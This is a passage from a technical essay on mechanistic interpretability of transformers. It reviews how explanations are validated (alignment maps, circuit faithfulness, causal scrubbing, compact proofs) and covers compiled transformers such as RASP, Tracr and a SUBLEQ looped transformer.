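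The other main experiment tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of openly available language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Given "Ana and Tom went home. Tom handed the keys to", a model should continue with "Ana". The candidate algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the person acting in the second sentence was named first. The algorithm uses this variable to pick the other name. The experiment used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the larger two learn the task. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless found maps that gave an IIA of 100% for all four sizes with random weights.

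A model can fail a task and still pass every swap because the map φ affects only swapped states, where it can supply the answer itself. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out, so the map cannot improve the model's ordinary answers.

The model with 410 million parameters starts to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The map needed therefore becomes simpler as training proceeds. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to find a clean level. Training changed how the model stored the variable, and one can detect the change by checking how simple a map is enough, but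 not by measuring IIA under a powerful map.

In a further experiment, some of the successful maps had low IIA when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training sentences. These maps had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than where the model keeps track of who is who.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strict limit on maps leaves a single correct algorithm, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

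They searched in both of the directions that interpretability researchers commonly use. In one, they started with circuits. For each subnetwork, they deleted the rest of the network and kept the subnetwork if it still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in the surviving circuits with a logic gate such as AND or OR. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. In the other direction, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under swaps. They tested only two algorithms this way, and both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 possible placements in the network.

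As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

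How serious this is depends on how much the explanations differ, and some differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of one circuit from another XOR network. In several, the first hidden layer has a neuron X for "not both inputs are 1" and a neuron Y for "both inputs are 0". One labelling describes a later neuron as "X or Y", and another as just "X". These readings disagree only if X is 0 and Y is 1, which never happens in an ordinary run because the inputs can't be both 1 and both 0 at once. But a researcher could force the combination by copying Y's value from a run on (0,0) into a run on (1,1), and then see which reading, if either, is right. The labelling test does not include such interventions, so many of the 45,543 explanations may be unresolved alternatives only because nobody has tried to separate them.

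The swap test is more selective, but it can still leave more than one explanation. For the same network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed. Two of those four are the same calculation with 0 and 1 exchanged in the intermediate variables. Real ambiguity remains, though, because one formula passes whether its "a or b" variable is assigned to one neuron or another.

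None of these networks is a transformer, and nobody can exhaustively search a large one. The closest Méloux and colleagues came was a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which are tiny, contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its much larger first part has any. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should explain why.

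These results count against the idea of one true level more than a leak would, because someone can find a leak and correct the description. Here, several descriptions make the same correct predictions on every test applied but disagree about what happens inside the transformer.

### Allowing only linear maps

The usual response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers who use swaps already do. This restriction relies on the common assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, that features are directions or subspaces spanned by a few directions.

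The architecture gives some independent support for the restriction. Each attention head or MLP block begins with a matrix multiplication, which can read a variable that lies along a direction. If extracting the variable takes an eight-layer network, the next component can't read it this way, and it is doubtful that the model uses it at all. But several layers in succession could decode something more complicated than one component can, and researchers have reported features that don't lie along single directions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

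The Pythia results suggest the same thing, because linear maps succeeded roughly when the model did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task. It would also be circular to assume linearity in order to run the test and then use the result as evidence that the network's representations are linear.

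Requiring linearity doesn't restore a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues placed algorithms in their networks by matching variables to groups of whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing any rotation, and they still found many placements. Linearity blocks the construction in the theorem, but it doesn't remove redundancy inside the network.

Lorenz and Tull's wiring condition, which forbids influences that bypass the algorithm's own connections, could serve as a different restriction. The map for P violates it because the unused second coordinate carries all the information about the input to the output, bypassing P. But the residual stream makes the condition hard for any transformer to meet, so it would probably also rule out most genuine descriptions.

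### Charging for the map

Instead of banning complicated maps, one could allow them but penalize their complexity. Interpretability researchers faced a similar problem with probes, such as Olah's dog-head classifier. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property it is meant to detect, so researchers proposed several corrections, such as measuring how well the probe learns arbitrary labels or plotting its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved and think alignment maps raise it again.

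Their own data suggest a workable version, which is to fit the same kind of map to the trained network and to a copy with random weights, and count only the difference in accuracy. The eight-layer map on Pythia then gets no credit, because it scores about 100% on both, while a linear map gets some. This comparison doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, but it identifies the worst cases, and testing on new names identifies others.

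Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a common currency for such trade-offs, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. They describe a network as a diagram D of components joined by wires. If L(x) is the length of a description of x in bits, the compositional description length is

L(D) + Σ L(f) + L(I)

The sum runs over the components f in the diagram, and I is the method that turns what the components compute into terms a person understands. The first two terms together are the representation complexity, and the last is the interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest total among explanations from which each explained component can be reconstructed to within a chosen tolerance.

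The combined length of the wiring, the components and the method of interpretation is provably an upper bound on the length of the shortest statement of the explanation, because anyone who has all three can derive the explanation from them. Since this is only an upper bound, a high total may just mean that nobody has found a good diagram yet. By this measure, redrawing a network as simpler parts improves the explanation if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation.

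Their worked example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into a shared part, an animal part and a colour part reduces the total to 1,824. If the colour part does not need the shared part, they can remove that connection, which reduces the total to 1,744.

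All these figures are for representation. Gauderis and colleagues give no number for interpretation, which they regard as subjective because it depends on the reader. They judge only that removing the connection does not increase it. But much, if not all, of the complexity of the elaborate maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem belongs under interpretation. The formula includes a term that would rule these maps out, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

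A naive calculation of description length would also penalize the wrong maps. An orthogonal matrix for the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 294,528 free parameters. At 8 bits each, describing it takes about 2.4 million bits, although the algorithm it locates may fit on a few lines. To give linear maps short descriptions, one has to decide that directions are a natural way to store information and design the code accordingly. Gauderis and colleagues recommend a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure people expect to understand. They prove that compression then always improves the explanation, provided the code ranks networks in the same order as the real difficulty of interpreting them. The choice of code still depends on an assumption about how networks store information, but the assumption is now explicit, so others can dispute it.

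### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the possibility that nobody needs a unique explanation. They point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion in different terms but predict the same experimental results. They also mention a dispute over swaps that seem to work by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Defenders of the method replied in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the network, which is a fair answer if prediction and control were the aim.

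Two descriptions could both pass the tests for a clean level, so a clean level does not have to be unique. But explanations that agree on every test so far can disagree on the next one. If one explanation places a variable in a certain neuron and another places it elsewhere, they may imply different answers about which neuron someone can safely delete. The two formulations of mechanics don't have this problem, because physicists can translate each into the other and so know that they agree wherever both apply. No one has supplied a similar translation for the thousands of explanations of an XOR network.

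Accepting several explanations is also a bigger problem for some purposes than for others. Someone who only wants to steer a model can use whichever description works. But if features and circuits are to be the foundation Olah wants, rival versions would have to agree at least on the claims people use them to check.

### What a claim about a clean level has to state

The claim that a model has a variable for who is acting can be tested only if it specifies which class of maps is allowed. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the claim is true even before training if eight-layer maps are allowed, but close to true only at the end of training if the map must be linear. The claim should preferably also include the score that the same class of maps achieves on a random network.

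A claim about an abstraction also has to specify the inputs it covers. If a map works on sentences with familiar names but fails on sentences with new names, it does not identify a general variable, and a test set that reuses the familiar names would not reveal the failure.

The choice of interventions matters just as much, because an explanation can pass one test and fail another. A test might delete everything outside a circuit, swap one neuron, swap a direction, or set an activation to a value that no input produces. An intervention can distinguish the readings "X" and "X or Y" only if it makes X false and Y true.

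Engineers fix and document the correspondence between a processor's circuits and its registers before anyone runs a program, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to make a program appear to work. With a trained network, researchers have to search for the correspondence, and they usually choose it by how well it performs on the same kind of test it is supposed to pass.

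## How leakage is measured in practice

After choosing the map, the inputs and the interventions, researchers still need a number for how much a description leaks. They use several measures. Most test only one boundary in the stack, and two reasonable versions of the same measure can score the same description very differently.

### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average over many tokens of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To test whether a list of features accounts for what a component does, researchers replace the component's output with an approximation built from those features and see how far the loss rises. They often report the result as a share:

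loss recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_replaced is the loss with the approximation in place, and L_removed is the loss with the component removed, usually by setting its output to zero. A score of 100% means that the loss is as low with the approximation as with the real component, and 0% means that the approximation is no better than removing the component. Researchers use this measure to test the boundary between components and features.

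The score depends heavily on how much removing the component raises the loss. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the approximation raises it to 3.3. If zeroing the component raises the loss to 9.0, the approximation recovers 5.7 of the 6.0 units, or 95%. If researchers instead hold the component at its average output and the loss rises only to 4.5, the same approximation recovers 1.2 of 1.5 units, or 80%. In both cases, the extra 0.3 lowers the probability of the right token by about 26% on (geometric) average, which a reader would not guess from a score of 95%.

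An average also hides how the extra loss is distributed across tokens. The extra 0.3 could come from a small increase at every token, or from an increase of 3.0 at one token in ten, where the probability of the correct token would drop to a twentieth of what it was. Improvements on some tokens can cancel failures on others. Because the measure uses only the final predictions, an approximation can score well even if it gives later layers inputs quite different from those they normally receive.

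### What a circuit does on its own

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. This tests the boundary between circuits and behaviour. Later parts of the transformer take the output vectors of the removed parts as input, so researchers have to choose what to put in their place.

The simplest replacement for a removed part's output is zeros, but the part's normal output may be far from zero, and later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training. Alternatives are the part's average output over many prompts or, in resampling, its output on a different prompt. Averages and resampled values keep whatever is constant across the prompts and remove what varies. For instance, if every prompt calls for a name as the next word, the replacement values can still carry the information that a name comes next,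 so the circuit has to supply only the right name. With zeros, the circuit has to supply that information too.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose how finely to divide the network, whether to cut whole parts or only the connections between them, and whether to do so at every token position. They also choose whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network. Seven earlier circuit studies each used a different combination.

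Miller and colleagues focused on the best-known circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2023. It performs indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues tested on Pythia. Let M be the full model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and let F be the same difference when only the circuit is working. The measure is F/M, as a percentage. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages, except at the token positions that belonged to the circuit, and they reported 87%.

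When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They find this worrying because this version most directly tests the original hypothesis, which was about connections at particular positions. Replacing what was cut with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing it with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they cut whole heads. Cutting at every token position also lowered the scores, and calculating the averages from a larger set of prompts raised them. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

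The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose, with invented figures, that M is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while F is 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, the scores of individual prompts also vary widely, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many single sentences.

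Another of their cases shows that the zero point also moves. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, an earlier study had located parts involved in recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all of the model's activations with averages lowers accuracy to about a third, the rate expected from guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport lowers accuracy to 0%, because those activations carry a wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under this second method. This does not refute the earlier study, which aimed to find where the recall happens, not to find a complete circuit.

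Which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation method, even in a model whose workings are known. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a RASP program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit works without this connection under resampling, which preserves the position information, but must include it under zeroing, which destroys that information. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-based circuit as the truth but searched for it with methods based on resampling, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. All three search methods were perfect when judged against the resampling-based circuit.

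So the removal method partly determines what a circuit score measures. This is less of a problem if researchers state the method, since "which parts choose the name, given that a name comes next?" is a reasonable question. But the 87% figure doesn't measure how much the circuit level leaks in general.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. A circuit that completes argument names in Python documentation passed the last of these tests. For two of the circuits, however, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model. These tests provide a point of comparison, which a bare percentage lacks, but they too need a removal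 method.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit score tests which parts of a network matter, but not what they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests what they do, so it applies at the boundary between circuits and algorithms. A researcher writes the network's computation as a graph and the proposed algorithm as a smaller graph, then states which parts correspond. The method then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the proposal is right.

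In one of Redwood's examples, the hypothesis is that part A of a network checks whether the first input number exceeds 3, part B checks the second number, part D reports whether either check succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input.

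The procedure starts at the output with a randomly chosen reference input. For each part that feeds the output and has a role in the algorithm, it picks another random input that agrees with the reference on the value that part is supposed to compute. It then repeats this for the parts that feed that one, back to the start of the network. Parts without a role get their activations from unrelated inputs, and a single run may combine pieces of dozens of inputs. After many runs, the researcher compares the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's.

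Scrubbing also detects the bypass in the earlier network with inputs a, b and c. Because the proposed algorithm has no such connection, scrubbing feeds the bypass a and b from an unrelated input. The score is 81.25%, the same as the network's IIA, because the two tests produce the same mixtures of inputs in this small case.

Scrubbing always substitutes real activations because it tests the claim that a part carries no relevant information about the particular input. Substituting zeros or averages would instead test whether the network could do without the part. Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing can miss errors, because it checks only whether the network and the proposed algorithm sort inputs into the same groups. Suppose that a part stores 1/x, for positive x, where the algorithm has x. Two inputs have the same x exactly when they have the same 1/x, so every permitted replacement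 restores the original value and the wrong description passes perfectly.

Vague proposals also pass causal scrubbing. If the whole network is one box labelled "computes the answer", scrubbing has nothing to replace. A score therefore means little unless you know how specific the proposal is.

### Checking each step of a 2-SAT transformer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that these methods judge a description mainly by the network's outputs. They want to compare the inner states too. They treat the network as a chain of steps t₁ to tₙ and the description as a program with matching steps h₁ to hₙ. A function αᵢ reads the network's activations after step i as symbols, much as an alignment map does, and a function γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. Let u be the activations just before step i on a random input x. Their four tests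 are these:

- Component equivalence: αᵢ(tᵢ(u)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(u)). Given the network's own state, one step of the program predicts the next state.
- Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(tᵢ(…t₁(x))) = hᵢ(…h₁(α₀(x))). The program predicts the state after step i from the input alone.
- Component replaceability: the network's final output stays the same if γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(u))) takes the place of tᵢ(u).
- Prefix replaceability: the final output stays the same if the program performs all the steps up to i, and γᵢ then hands its result to the rest of the network.

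Each equality has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, so ε is the rate of leakage.

Their main case is a two-layer transformer they trained on 2-SAT. The input is ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", using up to five true-or-false variables, and the task is to say whether any assignment of truth values makes every clause true. The network answers correctly 99.76% of the time. According to their description, the first layer stores each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons each test the clauses against some of the 32 possible assignments. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

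The first layer matched the program on every test formula when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as the same clause. When the order had to match, the error rate was 84.9%. Treating the two as equal is reasonable because they mean the same thing and the second layer responds to them in nearly the same way, but the measured error depends heavily on the choice of α. Replacing the first layer with the program changed the network's answer for about 4.2% of formulas, so the layer's vectors carry some detail that a list of clauses omits and later steps use.

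Palumbo and colleagues compared two interpretations of the 34 neurons. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if the formula is true under any of them. The other uses small decision trees, which can include exceptions. In the simpler interpretation, neuron 36 responds to formulas that are true when x₀ and x₁ are true and the other variables are false. The tree adds an exception for formulas that are also true when only x₁ and x₃ are true.

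| Test at the hidden neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts the wrong inner state | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes when the program replaces the steps so far | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, if γ does not exaggerate the activations | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simpler reading predicts the neurons less accurately but preserves the answer better. This is because its lists together cover all 32 assignments, so it amounts to a correct 2-SAT solver, and any correct solver would agree with a network that is almost always right. The output score of 0.29% is therefore poor evidence about this network's mechanism. Only the comparison of inner states shows that the simpler reading gets at least one neuron wrong for almost a third of formulas.

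The last row of the table concerns a convenience in γ, which sets every active neuron to 2 even though a neuron counts as active above 0.5. The researchers chose the higher value because a single neuron often responds too weakly to determine the answer, although several together can. "Any active neuron is enough" is therefore a simplification that holds only after the researchers strengthen the signal.

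The tests also depend on how finely one compares states. Palumbo and colleagues applied them to a network that adds numbers modulo 113. At one intermediate step, the program matched perfectly when they treated states as equal if the difference had no later effect, but it failed on every input when they rounded the values to one decimal place.

To test whether checking steps separately is enough, researchers damaged the first step of the 2-SAT program by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this alters about 9.5% of formulas. The results of the component tests for the second and third steps did not change, because each test starts from the network's own correct state. In the prefix tests, errors in the predicted neuron states rose from 18.2% to 21.2%, and errors in the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%. Most of the altered formulas still got the right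 answer, presumably because changing one clause often doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable.

These tests can miss errors when a network does the same thing twice in parallel. If the description is wrong about both copies, replacing either one may change nothing, because the other still supplies the right value. Detecting the error requires replacing both at once, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

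### Averages and worst cases

All the measures so far come from samples of inputs. For example, the first layer of the 2-SAT network matched perfectly on a sample of about 80,000 formulas, which implies with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.004% for formulas drawn at random in the same way. A failure that occurs once in a million formulas would probably not appear in a sample of that size, but someone choosing formulas to cause failures might find it quickly.

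Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers report the worst case for a circuit as well as the average. This is a modest step toward the standard expected of a processor's instruction set, which is supposed to hold for every program, including ones written to break it. However, the worst case in a sample covers only the prompts that researchers tried, and a guarantee over all inputs requires a proof.

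### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs of a network's accuracy to grade explanations of how it works. They trained 151 small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP block, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running such a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves how accurate it is. This requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible for longer inputs. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to give a shorter proof.

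The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. A proof based on this explanation combines a calculation of a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights with an argument that the guarantee holds for any weights. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the calculation must use the values that would reduce accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. It is like ablation with zeros, averages or resampled values, except that it uses the worst possible replacement.

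They first shorten the proof by using the structure of the head. They prove that a network answers an input correctly if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which keep the input's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from it. They then need to consider only three numbers at a time. In the shortest proofs, they consider only two and have to assume the worst case for how the separate pieces combine.

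| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Two at a time, with an averaging trick | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Two at a time, without the trick | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, which are 99.92% accurate, so the lower guarantees reflect looseness in the proofs, not errors by the networks. The last two rows show how much one insight into the networks can improve the guarantee. Suppose that two terms depend on the same number. A proof that finds the worst case of each term separately may assume that the number is 5 in one and 60 in the other, which is impossible. If we know that one term depends almost entirely on the shared number, we can move its average value into the other term, so that the number is the same for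 both. This doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

A more accurate explanation also gives a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. Some proofs treat the pattern of attention scores as a single direction, along which larger numbers get more attention. Guarantees were generally tighter for networks where this was more accurate, but even for the proofs with the clearest trend, it accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations regardless of how researchers found them, since the guarantee's tightness reflects accuracy and the proof's length reflects simplicity.

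The method covers every step from the weights to behaviour, so it accounts for leaks at intermediate levels. However, it can greatly overestimate the effect of small errors. In these networks the main direction of the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But the scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

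Suppose that 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1 at random, and the right answer leads by 5. Their total is typically about 1, and it overturns the answer less than once in a million times. A proof that uses only the terms' sizes has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, which gives a total of 10 and overturns the answer. A tighter bound requires a reason why the terms partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short, understandable reason exists. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

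If they are right, a level could be clean in practice without anyone being able to prove it. A weak guarantee may mean that the description leaks or only that the proof is crude, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. The evidence also comes from one-layer networks with a task that can be described in one sentence.

### Bounding what a description leaves out

Physicists often solve a similar problem. They can predict how a magnet behaves without following every atom, and can explain why the atoms' details hardly matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, the method physicists use for this, to neural networks.

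In each step of renormalisation, a physicist averages over everything finer than a chosen resolution, for example by treating a block of neighbouring atoms as one unit. The physicist then adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarser theory still predicts the right measurements. As the physicist repeats the step, some quantities grow in importance and others shrink towards zero. Those that shrink are safe to ignore at large scales, and the theory shows how fast they shrink.

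For a network, the aim would be a description at a chosen resolution, with a bound on how much the discarded detail can affect it, or at least a warning of when it can. Greenspan and colleagues call this property separation of scales. It would give a general reason why small unexplained errors fade rather than accumulate as one moves up the stack, which the compact proofs lacked. They also argue that an interpretability tool should stop at the finest structure the network has learned, since there may be nothing meaningful to find below that.

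So far this is only a research agenda. In a magnet, distance defines both scale and which atoms are neighbours. Nobody knows what should play that role in a transformer, where an attention head can connect the first word of a text directly to the last. Greenspan and colleagues mention context length and the strength of different patterns in the activations as candidates, and expect a natural scale, if one exists, to combine several. They do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions of the physical theory. A bad choice of scale could produce a coarse description harder to understand than the original.

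### From boundary scores to the whole stack

Without such a bound, separate scores for each boundary are not enough to calculate how many predictions survive all of them, because the total also depends on how the failures overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five boundaries preserves 90% of predictions. If failures at different boundaries are independent, 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of predictions survive all five. If failures never coincide, as the earlier calculation for a chain of five links assumed, only 50% survive. If they always coincide, 90% survive.

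Palumbo and colleagues derive the same formulas for their tests. If every step has an error rate ε, then after i steps at least 1 − iε of the predicted states are right, or (1 − ε)ⁱ if the errors are independent. With ten steps and an error rate of 10%, the first formula gives a lower bound of zero.

The total leakage can also be smaller than any of these figures imply, because an earlier mistake may not change the result of a later step. In the 2-SAT network, the decision trees predict the neurons' states wrongly for 18.2% of formulas, but the final answer wrongly for only 1.28%. Researchers also rarely report scores for different boundaries in the same units. Neither a loss recovered of 90% nor a circuit score of 90% means that 90% of predictions stay the same, so multiplying the two scores isn't sound.

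Boundary scores alone do not measure how much the whole stack leaks. That requires running the descriptions from bottom to top on the same inputs as the network and comparing the results, as the prefix tests do for the 2-SAT transformer.

| Measure | Boundary | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Components to features | Detail the features omit that affects predictions on average | Rare failures, errors that cancel, altered inner states; depends on the baseline |
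| Circuit score after removal | Circuits to behaviour | Necessary parts left out of the circuit | What the parts compute; depends on the removal method |
| Causal scrubbing | Circuits to algorithms | Bypasses, and parts that respond to the wrong distinctions | Descriptions that sort inputs correctly but name the wrong quantity; vague proposals |
| Component tests | Circuits to algorithms, one step at a time | Which step of the program is wrong | Errors passed on from earlier steps; parallel copies |
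| Prefix tests | Circuits to algorithms, from the input onwards | Errors that build up or fade along the way | Rare inputs; differences that the reading of states ignores |
| Compact proofs | Weights to behaviour | Anything that could lower accuracy on any input | Whether a weak guarantee comes from a leak or a crude proof |
| Scale-aware bounds (proposed) | Any fine level to a coarser one | How much discarded detail could matter | Not yet known, since no working version exists for transformers |

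## Transformers built to run known programs

A score for a trained transformer is hard to interpret because nobody knows the right description beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a program and setting a transformer's weights to run it. They then know the right description and the alignment map before testing, and can find out whether the architecture can support a clean level at all.

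### A programming language for attention

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP because transformers lacked an abstract model. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, already had one in finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

Every value in RASP is either a sequence with one entry per token or a grid with one entry for each pair of positions. A program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on). Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP block does. Select compares two sequences at every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, producing a grid like an attention pattern. For each position, aggregate averages the entries of a sequence that the grid marks, as an attention head does.

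This program reverses its input:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line finds the length of the text, which a transformer has to compute. Since 1 always equals 1, the select marks every pair. The average over all positions of a sequence with a single 1 in it is one divided by the length. On the input "hey" the program runs as follows:

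| Sequence | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | h | e | y |
| 1 if the index is 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average over all positions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| length | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| length − index − 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| reverse | y | e | h |

The program needs two layers with one head each. The first head computes the average, the MLP block after it takes the reciprocal and does the subtraction, and the second head moves the letters.

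RASP also excludes programs that a transformer could not run. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each decision in a select can depend only on the two positions being compared, because an attention score depends only on those two positions. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a language model in RASP, or in any other programming language.

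### Compiling a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out which heads and layers a program needs, but not the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that produces the weights. The compiler first translates RASP into an intermediate language, Craft, which its designers compare to assembly code, and then translates Craft into matrices.

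The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and maximum length are finite. The compiler then turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block, which acts as a lookup table for categories and a piecewise linear approximation for numbers. It turns each select and its aggregate into an attention head. The select determines where the head reads, and the aggregate determines what it copies. Finally, the compiler assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights.

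One of the compiled programs, which Miller and colleagues used in their ablation experiments, outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. For "xacx", an MLP block computes a variable is_x with the values 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages these values up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer.

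Because its variables have separate dimensions, a compiled transformer can meet the wiring condition that Lorenz and Tull proposed, which seemed hard for transformers to meet. Information about the input remains in the residual stream, where any later layer could read it. But each block's matrices read only the dimensions that its operation uses, so no influence bypasses the program's own connections.

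This tidiness takes up a lot of space. Tracr also omits the rescaling of the residual vector that most real models perform. It does not accept every RASP program as written, although Lindner and colleagues could compile versions of all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues described.

### A computer with one instruction

Each Tracr transformer runs one program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gives weights for a transformer that, like a processor, runs any program loaded into it. The program is part of the transformer's input, and its output becomes its next input, so it can run for as long as the program requires.

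The machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the machine jumps to instruction c, and otherwise it continues with the next one. With unlimited memory, this is enough to compute anything a computer can. For example, suppose that addresses a, b and z hold 3, 5 and 0, and that the program begins with these lines:

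```
1: SUBLEQ(a, b, 3)
2: SUBLEQ(z, z, 1)
```

Line 1 changes b from 5 to 2, which is positive, so the machine goes on to line 2. There it subtracts 0 from 0, gets 0 and jumps back to line 1. This time b becomes −1, so the machine jumps to line 3. Each of these three instructions took one pass through the transformer's nine layers.

The input consists of columns of numbers, some for the program, some for memory and at least one for a scratchpad where the calculation takes place. Every column has an address written in binary, with −1 in place of 0. If there are eight columns, an address has three entries. Its dot product is 3 with itself and at most 1 with any other address. To read from memory, a head compares the address in the scratchpad with the addresses of all the columns. Two columns match, the one to be read and the scratchpad itself, so the head returns the average of the wanted value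 and the value already in the scratchpad. An MLP block doubles this average and subtracts the old value, which leaves the wanted value.

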